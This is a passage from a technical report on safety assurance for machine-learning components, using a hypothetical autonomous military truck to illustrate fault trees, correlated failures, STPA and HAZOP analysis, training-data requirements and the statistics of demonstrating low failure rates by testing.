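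Published analyses follow a similar pattern. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) works through a pedestrian detector and adds a column for the model weakness behind each error. It separates remedies applied during design from those applied in use, and also recommends working backward from failures found in validation. Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management*, drew failure-mode trees for AI that advises crews on air and missile defense. Several of their hazards lie outside any single model, such as crews distrusting good advice or an AI aid choosing the wrong action when another aid disagrees with it. Cruz and colleagues rated the risks with a National Institute of Standards and Technology framework, so a program would have to rate them again under MIL-STD-882E. Both analyses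 are worked examples, and neither shows how many real failures such a table would miss.

### The truck's fault tree

The table treats each failure separately, but a collision may require more than one. The fault tree for the truck with a single lidar emergency stop has two kinds of junction, called gates. The event above an OR gate occurs if any one of the failures below the gate occurs, while the event above an AND gate occurs only if all of them do.

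- The truck does not stop for a person in its path (OR)
  - The brakes fail
  - Nothing triggers the brakes (AND)
    - The network misses the person: 0.001 per encounter
    - The lidar stop fails: 0.01 per encounter

The brakes have their own branch because a brake failure defeats both the network and the lidar. The calculation below omits that branch and assumes the truck hits the person whenever nothing triggers the brakes.

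A frozen network can have a failure probability because chance decides which inputs it meets. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, writes this as a sum over the inputs:

P(failure) = Σ e(x) · P(x)

Here P(x) is how often input x occurs in use, and e(x) is 1 if the network gets x wrong and 0 otherwise. The figure of 0.001 therefore applies to only one operational profile. The figure is an assumption in this example, and demonstrating it would require a separate test campaign.

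If the network and the lidar fail independently, engineers can multiply their failure probabilities. The result is 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001 per encounter, or 0.0005 over the 50 encounters in a truck's life. That lifetime probability is Remote, so the risk is Serious.

Now suppose that dust is the cause of some of the network's misses. Thick dust also scatters the lidar's pulses, and if engineers filter out the scattered returns so that the truck does not stop for every cloud, the filter may remove the person too. Say that dust defeats the lidar in 10 percent of the encounters in which the network misses someone. In the other 90 percent, the lidar fails at its usual rate of 0.01. Its probability of failure, given that the network has missed, is then

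0.10 + 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.109

Over a truck's life, this gives 50 × 0.001 × 0.109, or about 0.0055. The probability level rises to Occasional and the risk to High, although the network's miss probability has not changed. Engineers call dust a common cause because it makes both channels fail together.

| Case | Network misses per encounter | Lidar fails, given a miss | Probability per life | Level and risk |
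|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lidar | 0.001 | No lidar | 0.05 | Probable, High |
| Independent lidar | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.0005 | Remote, Serious |
| Dust defeats both in 10 percent of misses | 0.001 | 0.109 | 0.0055 | Occasional, High |
| Same dust, but the network never misses in clear air | 0.0001 | 1 | 0.005 | Occasional, High |
| Truck never drives in such dust | 0.0009 | 0.01 | 0.00045 | Remote, Serious |

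The last two rows compare two ways to spend the program's money. Eliminating the network's errors in clear air cuts its average error rate tenfold but hardly changes the probability of a strike. Keeping the truck out of thick dust leaves the average error rate almost unchanged but lowers the risk to Serious. A developer who reports only average accuracy would recommend the first option, even though the second reduces the risk more.

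Engineers can also work down the tree, from the acceptable probability of the top event to limits on individual components. Pai gives the example of a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft nears a no-entry sign. The safety assessment allowed a probability of 0.0004 per flight that missed detections would keep the system from tracking signs. With an average of two signs per flight, the limit for the learned component was 0.0002 per sign. For the truck to qualify as Remote, the lidar may fail in no more than 2 percent of the network's misses. It fails independently in 1 percent of them, so common causes can add only about 1 percent more.

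### How often networks and sensors fail together

The assumption that failures are independent was doubtful before anyone used neural networks. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which 27 programmers from two universities wrote the same program without communicating. Their versions failed on the same inputs much more often than expected by chance. One explanation is that people with similar training misread an ambiguous specification in the same way.

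Gottschalk and colleagues tested whether separately trained networks do better. They varied the training data, the layout and the initial weights, and measured the correlation between errors, which is 0 for independent failures and 1 if two networks always fail together. Even the most diverse networks had a correlation close to 0.60. For failure probabilities p₁ and p₂ and correlation ρ, the probability that both fail is

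p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If the truck carried two networks that each missed 0.001 of people, a correlation of 0.60 between their errors would make both miss in about 0.0006 of encounters. The second network would catch only 4 of every 10 people the first one missed. The dust example corresponds to a correlation of 0.03. Gottschalk and colleagues used small academic image sets, so the value of 0.60 may not hold for a truck, but the truck's correlation could be much lower than 0.60 and still be well above 0.03. They could train networks to have uncorrelated errors, but in their preliminary experiments this made each network less accurate.

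Larger detectors also tend to fail together. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, ran five detectors of different designs on images from a driving simulator. A single detector was wrong in 19.4 percent of cases, and all five were wrong together in 4.4 percent. If their errors were independent and each detector had that 19.4 percent error rate, all five would be wrong together in about 0.03 percent of cases. Using different designs still helped, since two detectors from the YOLO family shared errors in about 16 percent of cases, compared with 7 percent for the best pair of unrelated designs.

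However, combining models that make different errors does not guarantee a better system. *FailBench* (2026) compared 13 models that judge whether a robot has completed its task. Their errors mostly fell on different samples, yet a majority vote of the best three scored 0.78, against 0.76 for the best one alone. The truck does not use a majority vote. Either channel can trigger the brakes, which causes more false alarms.

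A different kind of sensor should fail more independently of the first camera network than a second network on the same camera would. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran a camera detector and a lidar detector on the same road scenes. Within 10 meters, the camera detector missed 18.7 percent of objects and the lidar detector missed 15.6 percent. If these misses were independent, the detectors would have jointly missed 2.9 percent of objects, but they jointly missed 5.2 percent. For pedestrians at all distances, they jointly missed 37.1 percent, compared with a predicted 29.4 percent, partly because both sensors detect distant people poorly.

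These figures do not establish the truck's risk level. Joint misses within 10 meters were 1.8 times as common as they would be if the misses were independent. Applying that ratio to the truck would give a life probability of about 0.0009, barely within Remote. The same data give a correlation of 0.16, and applying that to the truck instead would give about 0.026, which is Probable. Cao and colleagues also left weather and lighting out of their analysis, so their results do not cover dust. The program has to record its own network's misses and check what the lidar reported each time.

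Engineers can find possible common causes by checking whether each entry in the table's "possible causes" column would also affect the lidar. Strong light may be one, since *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports that it overexposes the camera and saturates the lidar. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) adds delayed data and calibration errors, which can put sensor readings in the wrong place while each sensor still appears to work normally. An attacker who can interfere with both sensors is another common cause. The program should repeat the check after each retraining.

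### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

Some mishaps happen while every component does what its designers intended, so a list of failures may not include them. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is the four-step control-structure analysis that Mutuel's Army office adopted. Analysts using it treat safety as a control problem and look for commands that are dangerous in a particular situation, whether or not anything has failed.

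1. Analysts list the people with a stake in the system, the losses those people want to avoid, and the hazards that could lead to the losses. They turn each hazard into a constraint. For the truck, one loss is the death of a person in the path, and one constraint is that the truck must not move toward anyone within its stopping distance.
2. They draw the control structure, which shows who or what commands each part and what feedback comes back. The truck's diagram includes the network, the brake controller, the supervisor and the dispatcher.
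3. They go through every command and identify the situations in which it would be unsafe.
4. They work out why each unsafe command might occur, or why the truck might not carry out a safe one. These loss scenarios lead to new requirements and test cases.

In the third step, analysts check four kinds of unsafe control action. For the network's braking request, the results might be as follows.

| Kind of unsafe control action | Example for the truck |
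|---|---|
| Not given | A person stands 40 meters ahead, and the network requests no braking |
| Given when it causes a hazard | The network requests hard braking for a shadow while a crewed truck follows closely |
| Too early, too late or out of sequence | The request comes when the person is 6 meters away, but the truck needs 8 meters to stop |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The truck stops for a person who then bends down in front of the bumper, below the camera's view; the request ends and the truck drives off |

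The last example would not appear in the failure modes table. The network correctly detects no person in the image, and the brake controller works as specified. The design is wrong because it treats "no person visible" as "no person there". A better detector would not help, but engineers could keep the brakes on until another sensor or a crew member confirms that the area in front of the bumper is clear.

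Mutuel argues for adopting STPA because it covers hazards that arise without a failure, as well as human contributions that come from doctrine or training. It also lets specialists in safety, software, cybersecurity and human factors work on one model at the same time. The office applied STPA to launched effects, drones that an aircraft releases in flight, and listed stakeholders ranging from commanders and maintenance crews to noncombatants. The analysis revealed missing interfaces and produced test cases that crossed disciplines. Mutuel does not describe the interfaces or compare the results with those of an ordinary hazard analysis, so it is hard to say how much STPA added.

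She concludes that such analyses offer an avenue "but not a complete solution". Results depend heavily on the team, which needs an experienced facilitator and people from operations, sustainment, engineering and training. STPA also produces no probabilities, so the truck's program would still need the fault tree to choose a level in the risk matrix. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) estimates that someone already working in system safety needs a few weeks to learn STPA, and recommends having one or two people try it on a single concern.

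### HAZOP-style methods and language models as analysts

Hazard and operability analysis, or HAZOP, comes from the chemical industry. A team applies guide words such as "no", "less" and "late" to each part of a design to imagine how it might depart from the designers' intent. In *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Conmy and colleagues (2022) adapted HAZOP to an underwater vehicle that finds its dock by camera. They apply the guide words to the whole vehicle, then to the steps of developing the model, and finally to the model's internal functions. In model development, "less" refers to an amount of data rather than, say, the volume of water in a chemical plant.

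Applying guide words to development is the most useful addition for the truck. Applying "less" to image collection points to the shortage of dusk images, which would be harder to find from the braking commands or the network's outputs. Applying guide words at the internal level is less convincing, because HAZOP depends on comparing behavior with the designers' intent, and developers can state an intent for "object detection" but hardly for each layer that contributes to it.

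In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) use HAZOP guide words to find hazards, then use a quantitative fault tree to turn a safety target for the whole system into a maximum error probability for the classifier. They tried their methods on simulated underwater vehicles and a real ground vehicle. This combination suits MIL-STD-882E better than STPA alone because it produces a number that engineers can compare with the standard's probability levels, although that number depends on how the tree treats common causes.

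All these methods take a lot of expert time, and several groups have tried using language models to reduce it. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, used GPT-4o to help with STPA on an app that recommends hiking trails. Starting with 20 stakeholders, they identified 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, and the model analyzed all the losses in a few minutes for under $2. With human supervision, they merged the hazards into 50, including some they would not have expected, such as recommending trails in dangerous conditions. This is a position paper with one example, and it does not measure how many real hazards the model missed. Omissions can also go unnoticed in a long list, since few reviewers will read 1,159 entries carefully.

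A second language model is a weak check on the first. In one set of tests in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen at random. More accurate models shared errors more often. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors become more similar as models become more capable.

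Analysts may also trust a language model's list too readily because it is fluent. *The Competence Shadow* (2026), on the limits of AI help in safety engineering, draws on research into automation bias and on trials of language models in HAZOP and STPA. The truck's engineers can reduce this risk by finishing their own tables before they ask a model for additions. They should then check each suggestion against the design and record which ones they rejected and why.

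## Specifying and checking the training data

Developers set a learned component's behavior largely by choosing its training data, so some engineers want reviewers to move their effort from the code to the data. Nagy (2021) argues in *Increasing Confidence in Machine Learned (ML) Functional Behavior* that testing a network's outputs or looking at its weights may give insights, but "direct measurements of inputs will provide facts". For the truck, a reviewer can count the training images that show a crouching person but can't find the weights that detect one.

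### The Navy's fourteen tasks

The Navy's March 2022 guidelines apply this idea through fourteen level-of-rigor tasks. Nagy developed the tasks using delivery robots as a sandbox system and divided them into five stages: requirements (1), architecture (2), algorithm design (3), algorithm code (4), and test and evaluation (5). Nagy's slides *Tips for CDRLs/requirements when acquiring/developing AI-enabled systems* (2022) assign the tasks as follows.

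| Task | Stages |
|---|---|
| 1. Decide whether the function is an AI Type | 1 |
| 2. Justify machine learning over conventional code | 1 |
| 3. Justify the function's autonomy | 1 |
| 4. Discuss best practices for development | 1, 2, 5 |
| 5. Compare the make-up of the training set with the mission's priorities | 1, 2, 4 |
| 6. Measure how often the most important attributes occur | 1, 2, 4 |
| 7. Discuss how the data set is generated or collected | 1, 2, 4 |
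| 8. Set aside randomly chosen test data before developers use any | 1, 5 |
| 9. Fill in tables for missing and sparse data | 1, 3, 5 |
| 10. Count right and wrong answers for each class | 3, 5 |
| 11. Plot detections against errors as the threshold changes | 3, 4, 5 |
| 12. Balance fitting the training data against performance on new data | 3 |
| 13. Analyze subsystem hazards | 3, 4, 5 |
| 14. Discuss best practices for the algorithm | 3, 4, 5 |

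Tasks 5 to 9 deal directly with data. The number of tasks a program carries out depends on the confidence it needs, on a five-level scale. Level 1 requires every task at every stage. Level 2 leaves out the code stage, much as MIL-STD-882E leaves out code analysis at criticality index 2. Level 3 also drops algorithm design, level 4 keeps only requirements and testing, and level 5 consists of tasks 1 to 4. The levels resemble criticality indexes but stand for degrees of confidence, so a contract should state which level each index requires. Level 1 would be sensible for the truck's network, which has index 1.

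### The AI Development Plan

Nagy (2022), in the paper *Tips for CDRLs/Requirements when Acquiring/Developing AI-Enabled Systems*, proposes that contractors deliver an AI Development Plan, which the program would add to the contract's list of required documents. The plan has five parts:

- The AI Justification Report covers tasks 1 to 3.
- The Best Practices Report describes how inputs reach the component and how the data set represents the mission.
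- The Measurement Report gives the quality and quantity of the training data.
- The Test and Evaluation Readiness Report explains how the program keeps test data away from developers and tracks versions of the data and the model.
- The Missing and Sparse Class Tables set targets for incomplete inputs and compare them with the actual data.

Nagy calls the arrangement of inputs the data's "modality". Modality 1 covers data from several sources, such as the weather reports, maps and pedestrian counts that feed the truck's route planner. Modality 2 covers a single source with many attributes, such as the truck's camera. Modality 3 combines the two, as in a network that uses camera images together with separate speed and weather readings. The training data should have the same form as the data the component will receive in use, including that data's faults.

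One such fault is confusing missing data with sparse data. Data are missing when a sensor or link fails and leaves the field blank. They are sparse when everything works but there is nothing to report, and the field usually holds a zero. A blank pedestrian count means the number of people on the road is unknown. If the software turns the blank into a zero, the route planner will treat the road as empty and may send the truck down it.

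The class tables have four sections, in which developers set targets for each class that the algorithm must recognize. The targets cover the number of data sources and attributes, the share of examples that contain the most important attributes, the success rate when some attributes are absent, and the balance between classes. A second set of tables records the actual figures, and the contract can allow these to differ from the targets by a set percentage.

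In task 5, the Training Set Alignment Test, a requirements team ranks the attributes by importance, and developers rank them by how often they occur in the training set. The test scores the agreement between the two rankings out of 10. A sandbox example with 17 attributes scored 8.3, and Nagy considers 7.5 a reasonable score to expect. For each class, task 6 calculates the share of attributes that count as primary and the share of examples that contain those primary attributes. Together, the two values fall in a green, yellow or red zone of a matrix, which determines how much justification the developers must provide. The red zone also requires a plan for supervising the algorithm when something unexpected happens.

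These measures suit the route planner better than the camera network, because the planner's attributes are already separate fields, while someone has to label each attribute in the images first. A high score means only that the attributes common in the data are the ones the team considers important. To use the score as safety evidence, a program would need data showing that networks trained on high-scoring sets make fewer dangerous errors in the field, data that an invented delivery system cannot provide.

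The sandbox study adds six questions about corrupted interfaces, the connections that bring data to the algorithm. In condensed form, Nagy, Sivapragasam and Edwards recommend asking:

1. Would the corruption create variations that the algorithm needs further training to handle?
2. Would it change the required make-up of the training data, or their modality?
3. Will developers consider these variations when they choose the algorithm?
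4. Will they need many more examples?
5. Will it be hard to find or create enough examples of the corruption?
6. Is there confidence that those examples represent the real corruption?

Suppose a loose cable blanks out the lower third of the truck's images. The developers could generate similar images and train the network on them, but it still couldn't detect a person lying in the blank part. A few lines of ordinary code that stop the truck when part of an image is blank would be safer, and reviewers could analyze them. The six questions start from the assumption that training might be the remedy, so a reviewer should first ask whether the network needs to process the corrupted input.

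### Writing data requirements and tracing them to hazards

A program can write a better contract by drawing on two publications on machine-learning assurance than by asking only for "representative" data. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (2019) lists four properties a data set should have, and *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) turns them into requirements a reviewer can check.

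*Relevant* data match the intended use. Images of German road signs are not relevant to a vehicle for British roads, nor are photographs from a drone to a camera on a truck's bumper. *Complete* data cover the range of conditions in the operating environment, including their combinations. *Balanced* data have a suitable distribution of classes and features. The AMLAS guidance gives the example of a model for detecting acute kidney failure that doctors would use for both sexes, although 93.6 percent of its training data came from men. *Accurate* data have correct labels and sensor readings, and the software that collects and prepares them works properly.

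Each data requirement should trace to a safety requirement on the network, and through it to a hazard. Four rows for the truck might look like this.

| Causal factor | Requirement on the network | Requirement on the data | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
| The camera is low, so people look different than in ordinary photographs | Request braking 40 meters before a person | Take all images at the truck's camera height and angle | Relevance |
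| People crouch or lie down at dusk | Miss no more than 0.5 percent of people at dusk | Include at least 200 images of each posture at dusk | Completeness |
| The network may rely on reflective vests | Meet the same limit for people without vests | Show vests on no more than half of the people | Balance |
| Labelers disagree about who is in the path | Detect anyone with any part of the body in the path | Label position by the part of the body nearest the path | Accuracy |

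*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a published safety case for an emergency brake that detects pedestrians, contains a matrix of this kind. Two of its requirements on the detector have no matching data requirement, which is not necessarily a gap. The truck's limit of 0.2 seconds per result, for example, depends on the chip as well as the network, so engineers have to test it on the truck. A program should check SMIRK's data requirements against its own hazards before copying them. One of them limits every image with pedestrians to a single pedestrian, but the truck will often meet soldiers in groups.

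The AMLAS guidance also calls for a written justification that the data requirements are sufficient. Machine-learning developers often treat requirements as implicit in the data. This is convenient for common situations, but mishaps are rare, and a data set not designed around them may contain few of the situations that lead to them.

### A coverage table for the truck

Engineers can make the completeness requirement concrete with a coverage table. For example, they might sort the 20,000 images of people in the truck's training set by light, dust, posture and clothing, with two or three values for each.

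| Conditions | Standing, vest | Standing, no vest | Crouching, vest | Crouching, no vest | Lying, vest | Lying, no vest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight, clear | 11,000 | 4,900 | 800 | 300 | 70 | 30 |
| Daylight, dusty | 1,300 | 480 | 90 | 25 | 5 | 0 |
| Dusk, clear | 640 | 240 | 50 | 15 | 5 | 0 |
| Dusk, dusty | 38 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

More than half the images are in one cell, and five of the 24 cells are empty. The set also fails the balance requirement, because 14,000 people, or 70 percent, wear vests. If the program requires at least 200 images in every cell, 16 cells fall short. The developers could fill them with 2,860 more images taken specifically for those cells, an increase of 14 percent. Another 20,000 images with the same mix as the current set would leave all 16 cells short, because the fullest of them would rise only from 90 images to 180.

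Counting images overstates how varied the data is. The truck's camera takes 10 images a second, so one soldier who crouches for 20 seconds produces 200 images, enough to fill a cell. The program should also require a minimum number of different people and places in each cell. The same problem affects task 8, in which testers choose test data at random. If they choose single images from a video, nearly identical images of the same soldier will end up in both the training set and the test set, and the test will overstate the network's performance. Testers should instead assign each whole encounter to one set or the other.

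Each added condition multiplies the number of cells. With three kinds of light, three levels of dust, three postures and four kinds of clothing, the table has 108 cells. Adding four distances, five kinds of terrain and three degrees of partial cover brings the total to 6,480. At 200 images per cell, the developers would need about 1.3 million images of people, many in combinations that rarely occur.

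Engineers can shorten the list by requiring only that every pair of values appear, which takes a few dozen well-chosen combinations. The data would then include dusk with dust and dust with crouching, but not necessarily a crouching person in dust at dusk. Engineers can use the hazard analysis to choose which larger combinations to add. For the truck, thick dust deserves the most attention because it can make the lidar and the network fail together, so a gap in the thick-dust data adds more risk than an equal gap in the clear-air data.

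### Errors in the labels

The labels in well-known data sets are wrong often enough to matter for safety. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) reports a check of ten widely used test sets, in which software flagged suspicious labels and people reviewed them. It estimates that at least 3.3 percent of the labels were wrong on average, and at least 6 percent in the validation set of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) estimates that about 6.5 percent of the questions in MMLU, a newer and popular test for language models, contain errors.

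Experts also disagree about labels. The AMLAS guidance cites a study by Krause and colleagues in which three retinal specialists labeled images of the eye. When the specialists settled each label by discussion instead of a majority vote, the same model's error rate fell by 30 percent.

For the truck, wrong labels can make the network look more or less dangerous than it is. If 40 of the 4,000 test images labeled "person" show no one, a network that correctly gives them low scores appears to have 40 extra misses. Testers will probably notice, because they examine the misses. The reverse error is more dangerous. Suppose labelers overlooked a person in 30 of the 6,000 images labeled "empty", and the network missed the person in 20 of those. The test counts those 20 as correct, so the reported miss rate is 12 in 4,000, or 0.3 percent, when the real rate is 32 in 4,030, or about 0.8 percent. People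 whom labelers overlook are likely to be in dust, shadow or tall grass, where the network also has trouble detecting them. A program can look for such errors by having a second team label a sample of "empty" images from the difficult cells, with the lidar record beside them.

### Synthetic images and scarce military data

Developers can fill the empty cells with computer-generated images, which let them place a virtual person anywhere and get a perfect label for free. However, Nagy reports that unrealistic background noise in synthetic data is known to be a main cause of poor performance in the field, though he gives no measurements.

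Research on street scenes provides some evidence on whether synthetic images can replace real ones in training data. In *Learning to Adapt Structured Output Space for Semantic Segmentation*, Tsai, Hung and colleagues (2018) trained a network on images from a computer game to mark roads, cars and people in real photographs. It scored 36.6 out of 100 for overlap with the correct areas, compared with 65.1 for the same type of network trained on labeled real photographs. The gap has since narrowed. In *MIC*, Hoyer, Dai and colleagues (2023) reached 75.9 on the same game-to-photograph task with a newer type of network. But they also trained it on unlabeled real photographs, so their result does not show that synthetic images suffice on their own.

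The truck's developers could therefore train on synthetic images if the program keeps real images from the same cells for testing. Nagy similarly advises giving testers priority for scarce real data, and possibly all of it. If a network misses 1 percent of people lying in dust in synthetic images but 15 percent in real ones, tests on synthetic images alone would not reveal the higher miss rate.

Real military images can be hard to get. Johnson (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence Systems*, notes that data may be classified, open to tampering or difficult to validate, and that collecting them may require expensive exercises or war games. Sometimes the data existed but nobody saved them. AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, has since quoted the commander of the Naval Research Laboratory as saying that sensing is now cheap and easy, though uncrewed platforms still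 need very large training sets. But cheap cameras mostly record common scenes. A truck fleet could collect thousands of hours of empty daylight road in a month and still have no picture of someone lying in dust at dusk. The program can stage that scene with volunteers and a parked truck for far less than an exercise would cost.

### What acquisition guidance requires

A program office will get little help from official guidance in writing these requirements. In their 2026 exercise, Lugo and Davis rated the software acquisition guidance on data governance as only "partial". The guidance explicitly covered protecting data and negotiating the rights to use them, but it did not specify what planning documents must contain on the origin of training data, label quality, data set versions or the data needed for retraining.

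The same guidance was generally sufficient for their comparison case, a conventional flight planner, because its weather and airspace data already had owners and update procedures. One analyst made all the ratings, and another might have rated the guidance differently. Even so, the consequence they describe is plausible. A program could own the right to retrain its network but find years later that nobody kept the labels or recorded which images the contractor used. The truck's contract should therefore list the images, labels, coverage table and labeling instructions as separate deliverables.

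### Whether data review can replace code review

A reviewer who reads "brake if the lidar reports an object closer than 12 meters" in the lidar stop's code can conclude that the computer will carry out that requirement. A review of training data can show only that the developers gave the network suitable examples, and the network may have learned something other than the requirement from them.

Suppose the developers fill the empty cells in the truck's coverage table by photographing every person lying down at one gravel test range, with orange cones marking the spot. The table is complete and the labels are correct, but the network may have learned to brake for orange cones on gravel. The table has no column for cones because nobody thought they mattered. Reviewing the data also can't reveal differences caused by chance in training. The network that missed 8 people at dusk and the one that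 missed 1 were trained on the same images with different random seeds, so a review of those images could not have distinguished them.

Nagy's writings answer part of this objection. He says that measuring outputs is also important, and tasks 10 to 12 measure them. He also accepts that training cannot prepare a network for inputs that nobody anticipated, and that its behavior on them cannot be trusted. Yet he expects tens of thousands of random variations to improve the network's odds in unforeseen situations. They will help only if they happen to vary the feature that matters, and random changes of light and posture would not have removed the cones.

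Other groups give data review a supporting role. In the AMLAS process, developers must also justify how they trained the model and verify it on a separate data set. In a 2024 Navy briefing, *Assurance in Context and Rigor for Employment of Autonomous Systems*, Lange, Coronado, Nagy and colleagues combine that process with the fourteen tasks and ask whether weak rigor would undermine the resulting argument. The European space standards body, ECSS, is more cautious about where to use learned components, and its *Machine learning handbook* (2024) excludes Category A, the most critical software. In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy* (December 2025), Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti still saw gaps to close before assurance for such systems could match that for conventional ones.

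Data review is still a better use of a reviewer's time than reading weights, because it can reveal the shortage of dusk images before anyone trains a network. But a program could formally replace line-by-line inspection with data tasks, complete them all, and claim that no index 1 task is missing. It would then avoid the default rating of High without knowing whether the network detects people lying in dust. To prevent this, the contract can pair every data requirement with a test on fresh, real images from the same cells, and treat the replacement task as incomplete until the network passes.

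## Estimating failure probability by testing

The truck's fault tree assumes that the network misses 1 in 1,000 of the people it encounters, and the program has to support that figure with evidence. According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), engineers have to rely on testing to verify large networks. The truck's testers can stage encounters with dummies and volunteers and count how often the network requests braking too late or not at all. They first need to work out how many encounters are enough to support the assumed rate.

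### The zero-failure rule

Let p be the probability that the network fails in one encounter. If the encounters are independent, the probability of n encounters without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A bad network can pass a short test by luck, so testers choose an n that makes this unlikely. For a confidence level C, they need

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − C

They take logarithms and divide by ln(1 − p). Because that number is negative, the inequality reverses:

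n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

For p = 0.001 and 95 percent confidence, the right-hand side is 2,994.2, so the testers need 2,995 encounters without a failure. At this confidence level n is roughly 3/p, so they need about ten times as many encounters to claim a failure rate ten times lower.

The 95 percent confidence level means that a network with a miss rate of 0.001 or more has at most a 5 percent chance of passing the test. It does not mean that the miss rate has a 95 percent chance of being below 0.001, because that probability also depends on what the testers knew beforehand.

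In this example, MIL-STD-882E's probability levels apply to a truck's whole life. With no backup, testers have to divide each limit by the truck's 50 lifetime encounters to get a limit per encounter. The last column below assumes that a team stages an encounter every five minutes, eight hours a day, 250 days a year.

| Claim | Failure probability per encounter | Encounters without a failure | Time to stage them |
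|---|---|---|---|
| The fault tree's figure | 0.001 | 2,995 | About six weeks |
| Remote, with no backup | 0.00002 | About 150,000 | About six years |
| Improbable, with no backup | 0.00000002 | About 150 million | About 6,000 years |

Waiting for people to walk into a truck's path by chance would take far longer. At one encounter per 100 hours, even 2,995 encounters would take 299,500 hours, the full service lives of 60 trucks.

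### The cost of a failure during the test

A single miss ends a zero-failure test. A program can decide in advance to allow one miss, and then it needs an n for which

(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

For p = 0.001, a test that allows one miss takes 4,742 encounters, 58 percent more than one that allows none. The program has to choose between them before testing starts. If it plans for no misses, sees one and then extends the test to 4,742 encounters, the chance that a network with a miss rate of 0.001 passes rises from 5 percent to about 7.6 percent, because the network can pass either the original test or the extended one.

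Retraining after each failed test raises the chance that a version eventually passes by luck. If ten retrained versions all miss 1 in 1,000 people, and each has about a 5 percent chance of passing a fresh test, there is about a 40 percent chance that at least one passes. A reviewer should therefore ask how many versions failed before the one that passed.

A network that meets the limit can also fail the test. One that misses 0.0005 of people, half the limit, has only a 22 percent chance of getting through 2,995 encounters without a miss. At 0.0001, the chance is 74 percent. Developers who want to be fairly sure of passing need a network whose miss rate is at most a tenth of the limit.

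### The limits of testing for very low rates

Two papers from 1993 explain why testing cannot demonstrate the lowest failure rates. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered software whose failure rate must be below about one in ten million per hour. Aviation often uses a target of one in a billion per hour for catastrophic failures. By the zero-failure rule, demonstrating that rate takes 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine and 34 years on 10,000 machines.

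They also examined whether redundancy avoids the problem. Engineers would have to show that the channels fail independently, which takes about as much testing as before. In the truck's case, the Remote level requires the lidar to fail in no more than 2 percent of the network's misses. To show this at 95 percent confidence, testers need 149 misses in which the lidar worked every time. If the network misses one person in 1,000, that takes about 149,000 encounters, almost the same number as for a test of the whole truck.

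According to Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, if an observer starts with no opinion about a system's failure rate, a system that has run for some time without failing has about an even chance of running equally long again. After 2,995 encounters without a missed detection, the network therefore has about a 50 percent chance of detecting everyone in the next 2,995. A fleet of 60 trucks would meet that many people in its lifetime. Littlewood and Strigini also considered evidence from proofs, past products and good development practice, and did not think it could justify claims of very low failure rates either.

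Bayesian methods can reduce the testing if the assessor has good reason to expect a low failure rate. The assessor starts with a prior, a distribution that expresses belief about p before the test, and updates it with the results. The difficulty is that few people can defend a complete distribution. Conservative Bayesian methods, which Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues developed in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011), need only a partial belief, such as a probability θ that the failure rate is no higher than some small value ε. They then assume the least favorable prior that fits this belief. In one form of the method, n encounters without a failure give at least the following probability that the failure rate is no higher than p:

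θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

For the truck, p is 0.001 and ε is 0.0001. An assessor who is 90 percent sure beforehand that the miss rate is 0.0001 or lower needs 830 encounters without a miss to be 95 percent sure that it is no higher than 0.001. An assessor who is 50 percent sure beforehand needs 3,270, more than the zero-failure rule requires, because the method uses the worst case for the other 50 percent.

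Strong prior beliefs do not make the lowest rates testable either. Someone already 90 percent sure of a rate ten times lower would still need about 41,500 encounters to show Remote with no backup. Dong and colleagues also note that the priors these methods need are difficult to obtain for machine learning, whose models lack robustness and have a vast number of possible inputs. They offer their own reliability model partly as a source of such priors.

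### Why frames are worth less than encounters

The zero-failure rule counts independent trials, which successive video frames are not. Survey statisticians have a formula for the number of independent observations that a clustered sample is worth. With n frames in clips of m frames each, and a correlation ρ between results in the same clip, it is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

A test with 3,000 frames satisfies the rule for p = 0.001 only if the frames are independent. If they come from 30 clips of 100 frames each and the correlation is 0.5, they are equivalent to 3,000 / 50.5, or about 59 independent frames. With no misses, the test then shows only that the miss rate is below about 5 percent, which is 50 times the claimed limit. Longer clips would hardly help, because at this correlation a clip is never equivalent to more than two independent frames. The formula is only an approximation when failures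 are rare, so it is safer to count each encounter as one trial. Encounters can also be correlated if the same few volunteers walk across the same stretch of road.

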